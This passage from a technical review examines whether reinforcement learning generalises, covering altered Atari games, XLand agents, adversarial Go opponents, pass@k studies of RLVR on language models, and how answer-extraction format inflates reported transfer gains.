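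The overlap does not show how much it raised the models' scores, because the pool contains every board that training could have used, and a particular run may have seen only some of them. The team therefore built a second test of 1,024 boards with no exact match in the pool, and their models scored 4.7 to 7.9 points lower on it. But they had to reject 4,828 of 5,881 candidates to find those boards, which left boards that the generator rarely produces and that may be harder. However, 728 of the 1,024 were still rotated or mirrored copies of training boards, which may have made the second test too easy, so the drop does not measure memorisation.

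The CoinRun team relied on having about four billion possible seeds to rule out repeated levels. This is safe as long as different seeds nearly always produce different levels, which is plausible for CoinRun's long levels but false for a small Sokoban board.

### Atari games made easier

When an agent fails on a harder version of its game, the added difficulty alone may explain the failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation by making the games easier, or at least no harder. They used an expanded version of HackAtari, a program that alters Atari games.

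The source code of the games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while the game runs. In *Pong*, a table tennis game, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position shows the ball's height. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, overwrites the paddle's position with its previous value so that the paddle stands still. Because the ball behaves as before, a player who watches it should hardly notice the change, but a player who relies on the opponent's paddle can no longer use it to judge the ball's height.

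The team tested DQN and two of its variants (MDQN and i-DQN), C51, PPO and IMPALA. All had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, with the random action repeats switched on. The agents then played 17 games and 32 altered versions, 30 episodes each, without further training.

For comparison, the team recruited people online and kept data from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes as a test and an altered version for another 15. People played 15 of the games, and the table gives scores before and after the change for some of these.

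| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stops moving | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Boxing*: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Freeway*: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
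| *Space Invaders*: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*. To compare the changes, Blüml and colleagues measured how much of its lead over random play each player lost. DQN lost 86 per cent of its lead in *Pong*. IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half of its lead in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally lost more.

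The drops are real and often very large. It is harder to say how common they are, because the team chose the 15 versions partly because most agents did worse on them and people were expected to do as well as before or better. Some of the other versions hardly lowered the agents' scores. When all the blocks in *Breakout* turned red, for example, DQN scored 144 instead of 123.

An agent can also lose a large share of its score and still do no worse than a person. In the altered *Pong*, DQN scored −15, which is within the uncertainty of the participants' −12, and IMPALA easily beat the participants. In *Space Invaders*, DQN lost most of its score but still had more points than the participants.

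Going by the published scores, IMPALA outscored the participants in 12 of the 15 original games but in only 5 of the altered ones. Its average over all the altered versions still stayed above human level, which seems to contradict the paper's title. But "human level" here means professional testers' scores on the original games, since no professional played the altered ones. The average is also an interquartile mean, so it leaves out IMPALA's worst results, which include several zeros.

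The title goes further than these results. In a note, Blüml and colleagues define "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily and on which deep RL agents systematically fail. That definition makes the title nearly true by construction. The experiment supports the narrower claim that agents trained on one version of a game often cannot play an easier version that people manage without trouble.

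### From a drop to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the drops that the agents pick "the right actions for the wrong reasons" by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that help them earn reward in training but are not what the task was meant to teach. The evidence is good for *Pong*, because the alteration removes one specific cue and leaves the ball unchanged, and earlier experiments found that hiding the opponent also lowered the agents' performance.

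A drop could have other causes, though. The altered game might be harder to learn than it looks, or the agent might not know any way to score in it. The 2024 HackAtari paper provides a useful check, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the altered games, using three runs of 10 million frames each.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
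|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stops moving | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| *Boxing*: player has only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| *Donkey Kong*: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO learned the altered *Pong* at least as well as the original, so the altered game was not too hard, and the drop in score must come from what the agent had learned before. *Ms. Pac-Man* shows the same pattern of scores but needs a different explanation. An agent that has practised in one maze and gets lost in another has learned the first maze, and it can fail this way without relying on a misleading cue.

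In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, even agents trained on the "easier" game scored nothing. With no enemies to punch or barrels to jump over, a person who knows the goal can simply walk to the top. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover the goal through reward, and it now earns no points until it reaches the top by accident. Delfosse and colleagues give a similar explanation. A drop to zero in these games is a real failure, but it is poor evidence that the agent learned a shortcut.

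The form of the input also affects how well an agent generalises. Blüml and colleagues tested a version of PPO that used the same learning algorithm but received only the objects on the screen, with the background removed. It scored 12 in the altered *Pong*, where ordinary PPO scored −15, and 80 in the recoloured *Boxing*, where ordinary PPO scored −1. In *Kangaroo*, this version scored zero as well.

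### Is the comparison with people fair?

People come to an Atari game with decades of experience, so if their boxer turns red, they assume it is still the same boxer. The agents started with random network weights, and each was trained on only one game, in one set of colours.

The test conditions also favoured people. They played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning for another 15 minutes, while the agents' networks no longer changed. At least one of the information pages shown to participants described the alteration ("All cars are stopped"). Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice or from being told about the alteration.

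This objection does not excuse the agents that failed. An agent said to have mastered *Pong* should be able to beat an opponent that stands still, however people manage it. But the objection does weaken a broader conclusion about RL as a way of learning, because the experiment compares people who have a lifetime of varied experience with agents that have none. Experiments with CoinRun had already shown how much variety in training matters. A fairer test of RL would give the agent a wide range of experience first.

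### Agents trained on many tasks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran two large experiments of this kind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. A generator varied the landscape, objects, other players and goal. As part of its input, the agent received a goal such as bringing two objects together or staying out of another player's sight. The last generation of agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

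The team then tested the agents on tasks it had kept out of training, including hand-written ones such as hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in all but a handful of the computer-generated test tasks, and those were impossible for people too. An agent can earn some reward without playing a task well, but one that had merely memorised its training tasks would not have earned it so consistently.

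*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, published by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team in 2023, tested an agent called AdA in a version of XLand with hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch. AdA had several attempts at each new task and needed to discover the rules by experimenting. Its network stayed fixed during these attempts, so any improvement came from remembering what had happened earlier. On hand-written tasks that it had not trained on, AdA improved within a few minutes, at roughly the pace of human players.

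These results are strong evidence against the idea that RL can only produce narrow specialists, but weaker evidence about performance outside the training distribution. The held-out tasks combined familiar elements in new ways, while the controls, the physics, the kinds of object and the language used to write the goals stayed the same. A task could therefore be new even though the generator could have produced every part of it during training. Neither experiment tested whether an XLand agent could play *Pong*, or any other game with different graphics and controls.

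### Opponents that look for a weakness

Go programs trained on millions of games against themselves, which gave them as much variety as a single game can offer, and they became far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the best of these programs. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet human amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developers later trained their program against such attacks, but Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, found that newly trained opponents could still defeat the defended versions.

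KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense that people who play normally lose to it. The defeats disprove the stronger claim that it plays well in every position an opponent can create. Its average result over ordinary games could not have tested that claim, however many games were included.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Tests of this kind increasingly involve language models. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation reported at the launch that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

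By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The March scores are therefore out of date as proof that AI systems cannot handle unfamiliar games.

It is unclear how much of this progress is due to RL. Like the human players of HackAtari, GPT-6.2 Astra brings a great deal of prior experience, which it gained from text before any RL. The models tested in March and in November also differ in much more than their RL training, and the setup alone changed the same model's score by almost 30 points. Isolating the effect of RL would require testing one model before and after its RL training with the same setup, and the reported scores include no such pair. Developers could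 also have trained their models on similar games in those eight months, and the scores don't establish how unfamiliar the test still was by November.

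## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Testing a model before and after RL, on the same problems and with the same prompt, shows how much its score rose, but not whether it learned to do something new. A base model that fails a problem on its first attempt might solve it on its fiftieth, in which case RL may only have made the model more likely to solve it on any given attempt.

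### What counts as a new ability

A model's **reliability** on a problem is the probability $p$ that it solves the problem in one attempt. **Sharpening** raises the probability of answers the model could already produce, without adding new ones. If the base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts and the trained model in 90 per cent, RL has made the model far more reliable, and sharpening is the obvious explanation.

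A **new ability** could mean that $p$ was exactly zero before training and is higher afterwards. No training method could add one by that definition, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at each step. It therefore gives some probability to every text of finite length, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). That includes proofs of theorems nobody has proved yet.

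A more useful definition sets a budget of attempts. An ability is new if the base model fails in all of, say, 256 attempts and the trained model succeeds within the same budget. RL could add an ability in this sense by raising $p$ from one in a million to one in ten. Under the strict definition, the same change is sharpening, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model learned anything new.

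Other researchers use "new ability" to mean a way of reasoning that the base model does not use. Testing for this requires examining the model's reasoning, because a correct answer does not show how the model reached it.

### How pass@k works

The usual measurement is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for a single problem

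$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each of them in 2 per cent of attempts. After RL, the model solves the first problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
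| Base model | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The RL model does better with up to 34 attempts, and the base model does better from 35 onwards. The RL model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a correct answer straight away, and the base model for someone who has a program that checks answers and time for 256 attempts.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ answers per problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

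$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ wrong answers divided by the number of ways to pick any $k$ answers. With four answers, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula gives 0.44. That shortcut is too low on average, but the estimator is unbiased. When $n$ equals $k$, however, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved.

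### Where base models overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL versions that other teams had trained from them. The six mathematics tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME'24. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and typically produced between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

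The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$ attempts. On AIME'24, an RL model that started nearly 30 points ahead also lost its lead. A prompt unsuited to the base models cannot explain why the RL models fell behind, because it would have made the base models look weaker.

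A more serious worry is that models may reach correct answers by lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to about 64 per cent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME'24, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems (leaving out an ambiguous seventh), and the RL model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the same crossing appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

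Yue and colleagues compared RL with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored clearly higher than the original model across the whole pass@k curve. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve. But DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that had gone through RL, so the comparison does not show where DeepSeek-R1's solutions originally came from.

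Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by imitating written solutions and the other by RL. On Minerva, the RL version scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8 per cent against 36.0), but the imitation version scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 per cent against 55.2).

### From the curves to a boundary

Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning abilities of current RL models are bounded by those of their base models. Their argument can be set out as follows:

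1. Given enough attempts, the base model solves the problems that the RL model solves.
2. It solves them by sound reasoning and not by guessing.
3. The RL model's solutions are ones that the base model was already likely to write.
4. RL therefore made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones.

The claim that RL models solve only problems their base models also solve is nearly right. On AIME'24, the RL version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. One exception, which may have been luck, appears in a published extract from a programming test, where the RL model solved 20 problems, including one that its starting model had not solved.

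The curves don't always cross, either. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, and on MATH500 all six versions had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. They then continued training with one algorithm, GRPO, and tested it on MATH500 and on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
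|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in pass@1 and lost almost nothing in pass@256. The later steps added little reliability and lowered coverage on the harder test by about 4 points. The drop in coverage looks more like a side effect of continued training than a fixed boundary.

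The evidence that the base model was already likely to write the RL model's solutions comes from perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL} = (q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$, given the problem and the earlier tokens. Under the base model, the RL model's answers had about the same perplexity as the lowest-perplexity answers from the base model itself. Yue and colleagues ran this test on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, which can hide a decisive step. If a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

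Even with exact measurements, a fall in pass@256 would not show that RL added nothing, because it reflects both gains and losses. If RL lets a model solve 40 new problems in 256 attempts but makes it fail 150 others it could solve before, pass@256 falls despite the 40 gains.

Yue and colleagues limited their main conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The claim that RL cannot teach a language model anything new is therefore stronger than their experiments support. They come close to making that claim in places, for example when they describe RL as "fundamentally bounded" by the base model.

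### Training for longer

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged RL, that earlier experiments were too short and covered too few subjects. They reported that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve, especially among the kinds it handled badly before RL.

Long training is difficult because a model tends to settle on a narrow set of answers. Once all its answers to a problem are equally good or bad, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how they kept one of these models learning in *Scaling Up RL*. They penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and whenever progress stalled they replaced the reference with a recent copy, which allowed it to drift further. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It trained for roughly 16,000 GPU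 hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

The model's average score on the puzzles rose by 54.8 points. Part of this gain came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in a box when the task asked for special tags. *Scaling Up RL* also reports only average scores for single attempts, which cannot distinguish sharpening from expansion.

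Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, ran that test. They gave the models up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and compared the results problem by problem. The table shows how many problems each pair of models solved at least once.

| RL model | Solved by both | Only after RL | Only before RL | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
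| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

All four models lost the ability to solve more problems than they newly learned to solve. Much of ProRL's improvement was in reliability. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, for example, it succeeded in 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every instance. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and its starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent.

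On three other puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, with 95 per cent confidence. Some of the 48 gains may still be flukes, because a single correct answer was enough to count. But the three puzzles are good evidence that RL can bring solutions within practical reach. They do not show that expansion is ProRL's main effect, since newly solved problems were only 2 per cent of those the model solved.

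### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to pass@k itself because they suspected that base models reach many of their correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the final answer are both correct. The estimator is the same except that $c$ counts only the attempts that pass both checks.

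There were too many solutions to mark by hand, so another language model with 8 billion parameters judged each one several times. The team calculated the results under a strict rule that required every verdict to be favourable, a lenient rule that required only one, and a majority vote. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RL.

The base model caught up with the RL model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME'24 and AIME'25, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. On MATH-500 and another fairly easy test, the base model needed only a few attempts to produce sound solutions, so the two models differed little. RL did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because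 Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers, while the RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

These results weaken the case that the base model already solves the hardest problems with sound reasoning. They partly conflict with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which found sound solutions from a base model to most of the hard problems examined. Those checks covered only a handful of problems and a smaller model. Wen and colleagues covered far more answers but relied on a fallible judge. The judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that left steps out of its written answer would lose marks even if it had found a valid method.

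Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that unsound reasoning does so 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

On average, an attempt with sound reasoning then earns 0.49 more than this, and one with unsound reasoning earns 0.21 less, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning. This explanation assumes the model already produces some sound reasoning, so it is compatible with sharpening. It fails when a faulty habit produces correct answers more often than sound reasoning does.

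The version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims that RL can extend the reasoning boundary in mathematics and coding. The mathematics claim rests mainly on two exams of 30 problems each and one pair of models. These results support the conclusion that this RL model produced sound solutions to more of those problems. A general claim about RL would need tests on more models and a judge whose errors are better known.

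### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the whole set 20 times with eight attempts per problem in each round. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

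The formula for pass@k helps to explain this. The benefit of a small increase in $p$ is its derivative:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 256$, this is 256 when $p$ is zero and nearly zero when $p$ is 1/8. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight is almost certain to be solved in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can raise reliability but not coverage, and it further concentrates the model on the kinds of answer it already gives most often. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and by the pass@256 measure, most updates in ordinary RL are overtraining.

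On three tests that were not part of the training, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of those problems, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Chance accounts for some of these changes. Suppose a model's true success rate stays the same and it produces only one correct answer across two tests of 256 attempts each. That answer is equally likely to fall in either test, so a problem can seem to become solvable or unsolvable by luck. If there are five correct answers, there is about a 3 per cent chance that all of them fall in the later test. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than for gains.

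An experiment supports the idea more directly. When the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two benchmarks they report. Updating it on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher success rates.

A model can learn from a problem even when all eight of its attempts fail. In this experiment each wrong answer earned −1, so training made those answers less likely and left more probability for others, including correct ones that had not yet appeared. The model could also already solve many of these problems if given more attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p = 0.05$, it will fail eight times in a row in 66 per cent of cases, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

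Based on these results, the team designed a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 on Minerva from 24.4 to 37.1 per cent, while pass@256 went from 80.9 to 81.1. Pass@256 stayed at 78.5 on OlympiadBench and rose from 53.3 to 63.3 on AIME'25, a difference of three problems out of 30. Each method had only one training run, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Still, the results on the two larger tests suggest that a model can become much more reliable without losing coverage, though they are weaker evidence that it can go far beyond the base model.

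*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a reason not to train on hard problems indiscriminately. It sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them and found that those of medium difficulty helped most. The hardest gave weak and unstable gains, and sometimes damaged abilities the model already had. In one case the model earned full reward on a geometry problem by writing only the answer, 40. These experiments used GRPO, under which the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a rare success is strongly reinforced, even if it was lucky. The penalties that Chen and colleagues used avoid that particular danger. The two papers also measured different things, since the difficulty study mainly looked at accuracy on a single attempt.

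### Which decisions RL changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the individual choices that lead to an answer, whereas pass@k compares finished answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers with occasional help from the RL model. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely tokens and used the RL model's token when the two differed. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

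The RL model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain. The RL model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 per cent, recovering 35 per cent of the gain. The RL model's later choices added another 5.2 points.

Those choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the team made the base model write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places, its score fell to 4.5 per cent. The RL model had apparently learned where checking was useful, as well as many less noticeable choices of wording.

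Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening literally, by sampling from the base model in a way that favours answers to which it gives a high overall probability. This recovered about 18 per cent of the RL gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent improvement on the AIME. RL therefore did something more selective than exaggerate all of the base model's preferences. The test is imperfect, because the sampling method also produced more repetitive or unfinished answers.

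With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Evidently, a model can keep some of what it learns from RL without the usual loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues state that this does not prove that RL created reasoning paths the base model lacked. Running two models at every step also means that each attempt takes more computation.

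Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small model, saved during training. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's worked solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from its internal activity. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example with an error above one without, so 0.5 is chance. For one type of error, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 in all 13 versions, with no clear trend, and two other types showed the same pattern. Probes could tell early versions from late ones by the model's activity at the final answer (0.93), but hardly at all by its activity during the reasoning.

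This evidence doesn't fully support the title. The earliest version tested had already been through 200 steps of RL, so the experiment would miss any change during those steps. The signal for planted arithmetic errors stayed the same, but other parts of the model's reasoning, such as choosing a method, may have changed.

Bangera and Gupta also report that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent during training, and they take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But one would also expect pass@256 to rise if RL had added something. The rise amounts to three more problems solved out of 128, which is too few to support either conclusion.

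### Open problems in mathematics

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the problems all have known answers. In 2026, much stronger systems solved previously unsolved problems. For example, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

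In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

Present systems can therefore produce new mathematics. Contamination cannot explain a genuinely new result, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that did not yet exist. These cases are evidence against the claim that language models only repeat solutions from their training data.

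They do not show what RL contributed because, as with the unfamiliar games, the finished system's success could come from its earlier training on text and worked solutions, from RL, from long reasoning before it answers, or from a combination of these. The model before RL might have found the same counterexample once in 10,000 attempts. RL would then have made a very rare success frequent enough to be useful, which is valuable but counts as sharpening if the budget is 10,000 attempts.

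To find out, a laboratory would have to give the same problems to the model from before its RL training, with the same tools, time and number of attempts. The Jacobian counterexample would suit such a test because it is quick to check. A program could count the correct answers among a million proposals from the base model. If there were none, the case for a new ability in the practical sense would be strong. The laboratory would also need a third model, trained on the same problems for equally long without RL, to show that the gain came from RL and not just from more training.

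## Whether gains carry over to untrained subjects

Most RLVR training uses mathematics and code. Developers often also test the trained models on medicine, law or general science, and treat a higher score there as a sign that the model reasons better in general. Researchers use the term "transfer" for a gain on tasks outside the domain rewarded in training.

It is harder to define where a domain ends than where a set of game levels ends. ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI-3), counts as outside mathematics, but one of its questions requires division to find a girl's average speed over a 100-metre run.

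### One answer, two scores

An answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in a model's text so it can be scored. If RL changes where a model writes its answer, the score can rise even if the answers are no better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had already listed extraction failures among the possible causes of low baselines.

Lyu (2026) measured the effect on released models in *Same Answer, New Box*. On the running question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The SimpleRL-Zoo project's RL-trained version of that model wrote the letter inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. Both were right, but only the RL model is scored as correct if the extractor reads only boxes.

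Lyu scored each output twice, once with an extractor copied from public code ($h$) and once with a fixed extractor ($\omega$) that accepts a letter in a box or a plain statement such as "the answer is B". If the fixed extractor finds no answer, the item counts as wrong for either model. Each extractor yields its own gain:

$$g_{\text{rep}} = \text{acc}(\text{RL}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h)$$

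$$g_{\text{fix}} = \text{acc}(\text{RL}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)$$

The format gain is the reported gain minus the gain measured with the fixed extractor, $D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}$, and the format share is $D / g_{\text{rep}}$. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with the extractor that reads only boxes and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68 per cent of the reported gain.

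Even 9.8 points overstates the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the RL model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had chosen the right option but had usually written it on its own line, which the fixed extractor does not accept. The next table shows the results of five extractors on the same outputs.

| Extractor | What it accepts | Gain from RL (points) |
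|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated answer | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, otherwise a letter in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Lyu also had other language models grade the responses to 80 of these questions. They marked both models correct 90 per cent of the time, so RL probably changed little here except where the answer appears.

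### The pooled result

The main analysis covers four pairs of base and RL models, all with about 7 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, MMLU (questions from dozens of school and university subjects) and the harder MMLU-Pro. One prompt asked for the answer in a box and the other did not. Each comparison uses one pair, one test, one prompt and one copied extractor. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons with a clear reported gain in which the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' answers.

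The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but the average under the fixed extractor was 4.0, so 82 per cent of the reported gain was format gain. Among outputs with a readable answer, 27 per cent of the base models' and 58 per cent of the RL models' contained a box. When the prompt asked for a box, format gain still made up 79 per cent of the reported gain, because the base models followed the request less often than the RL models did.

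Keeping only comparisons with a clear reported gain could inflate the share, because a large format gain makes a comparison more likely to qualify. When Lyu pooled every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain, the share fell to 75 per cent.

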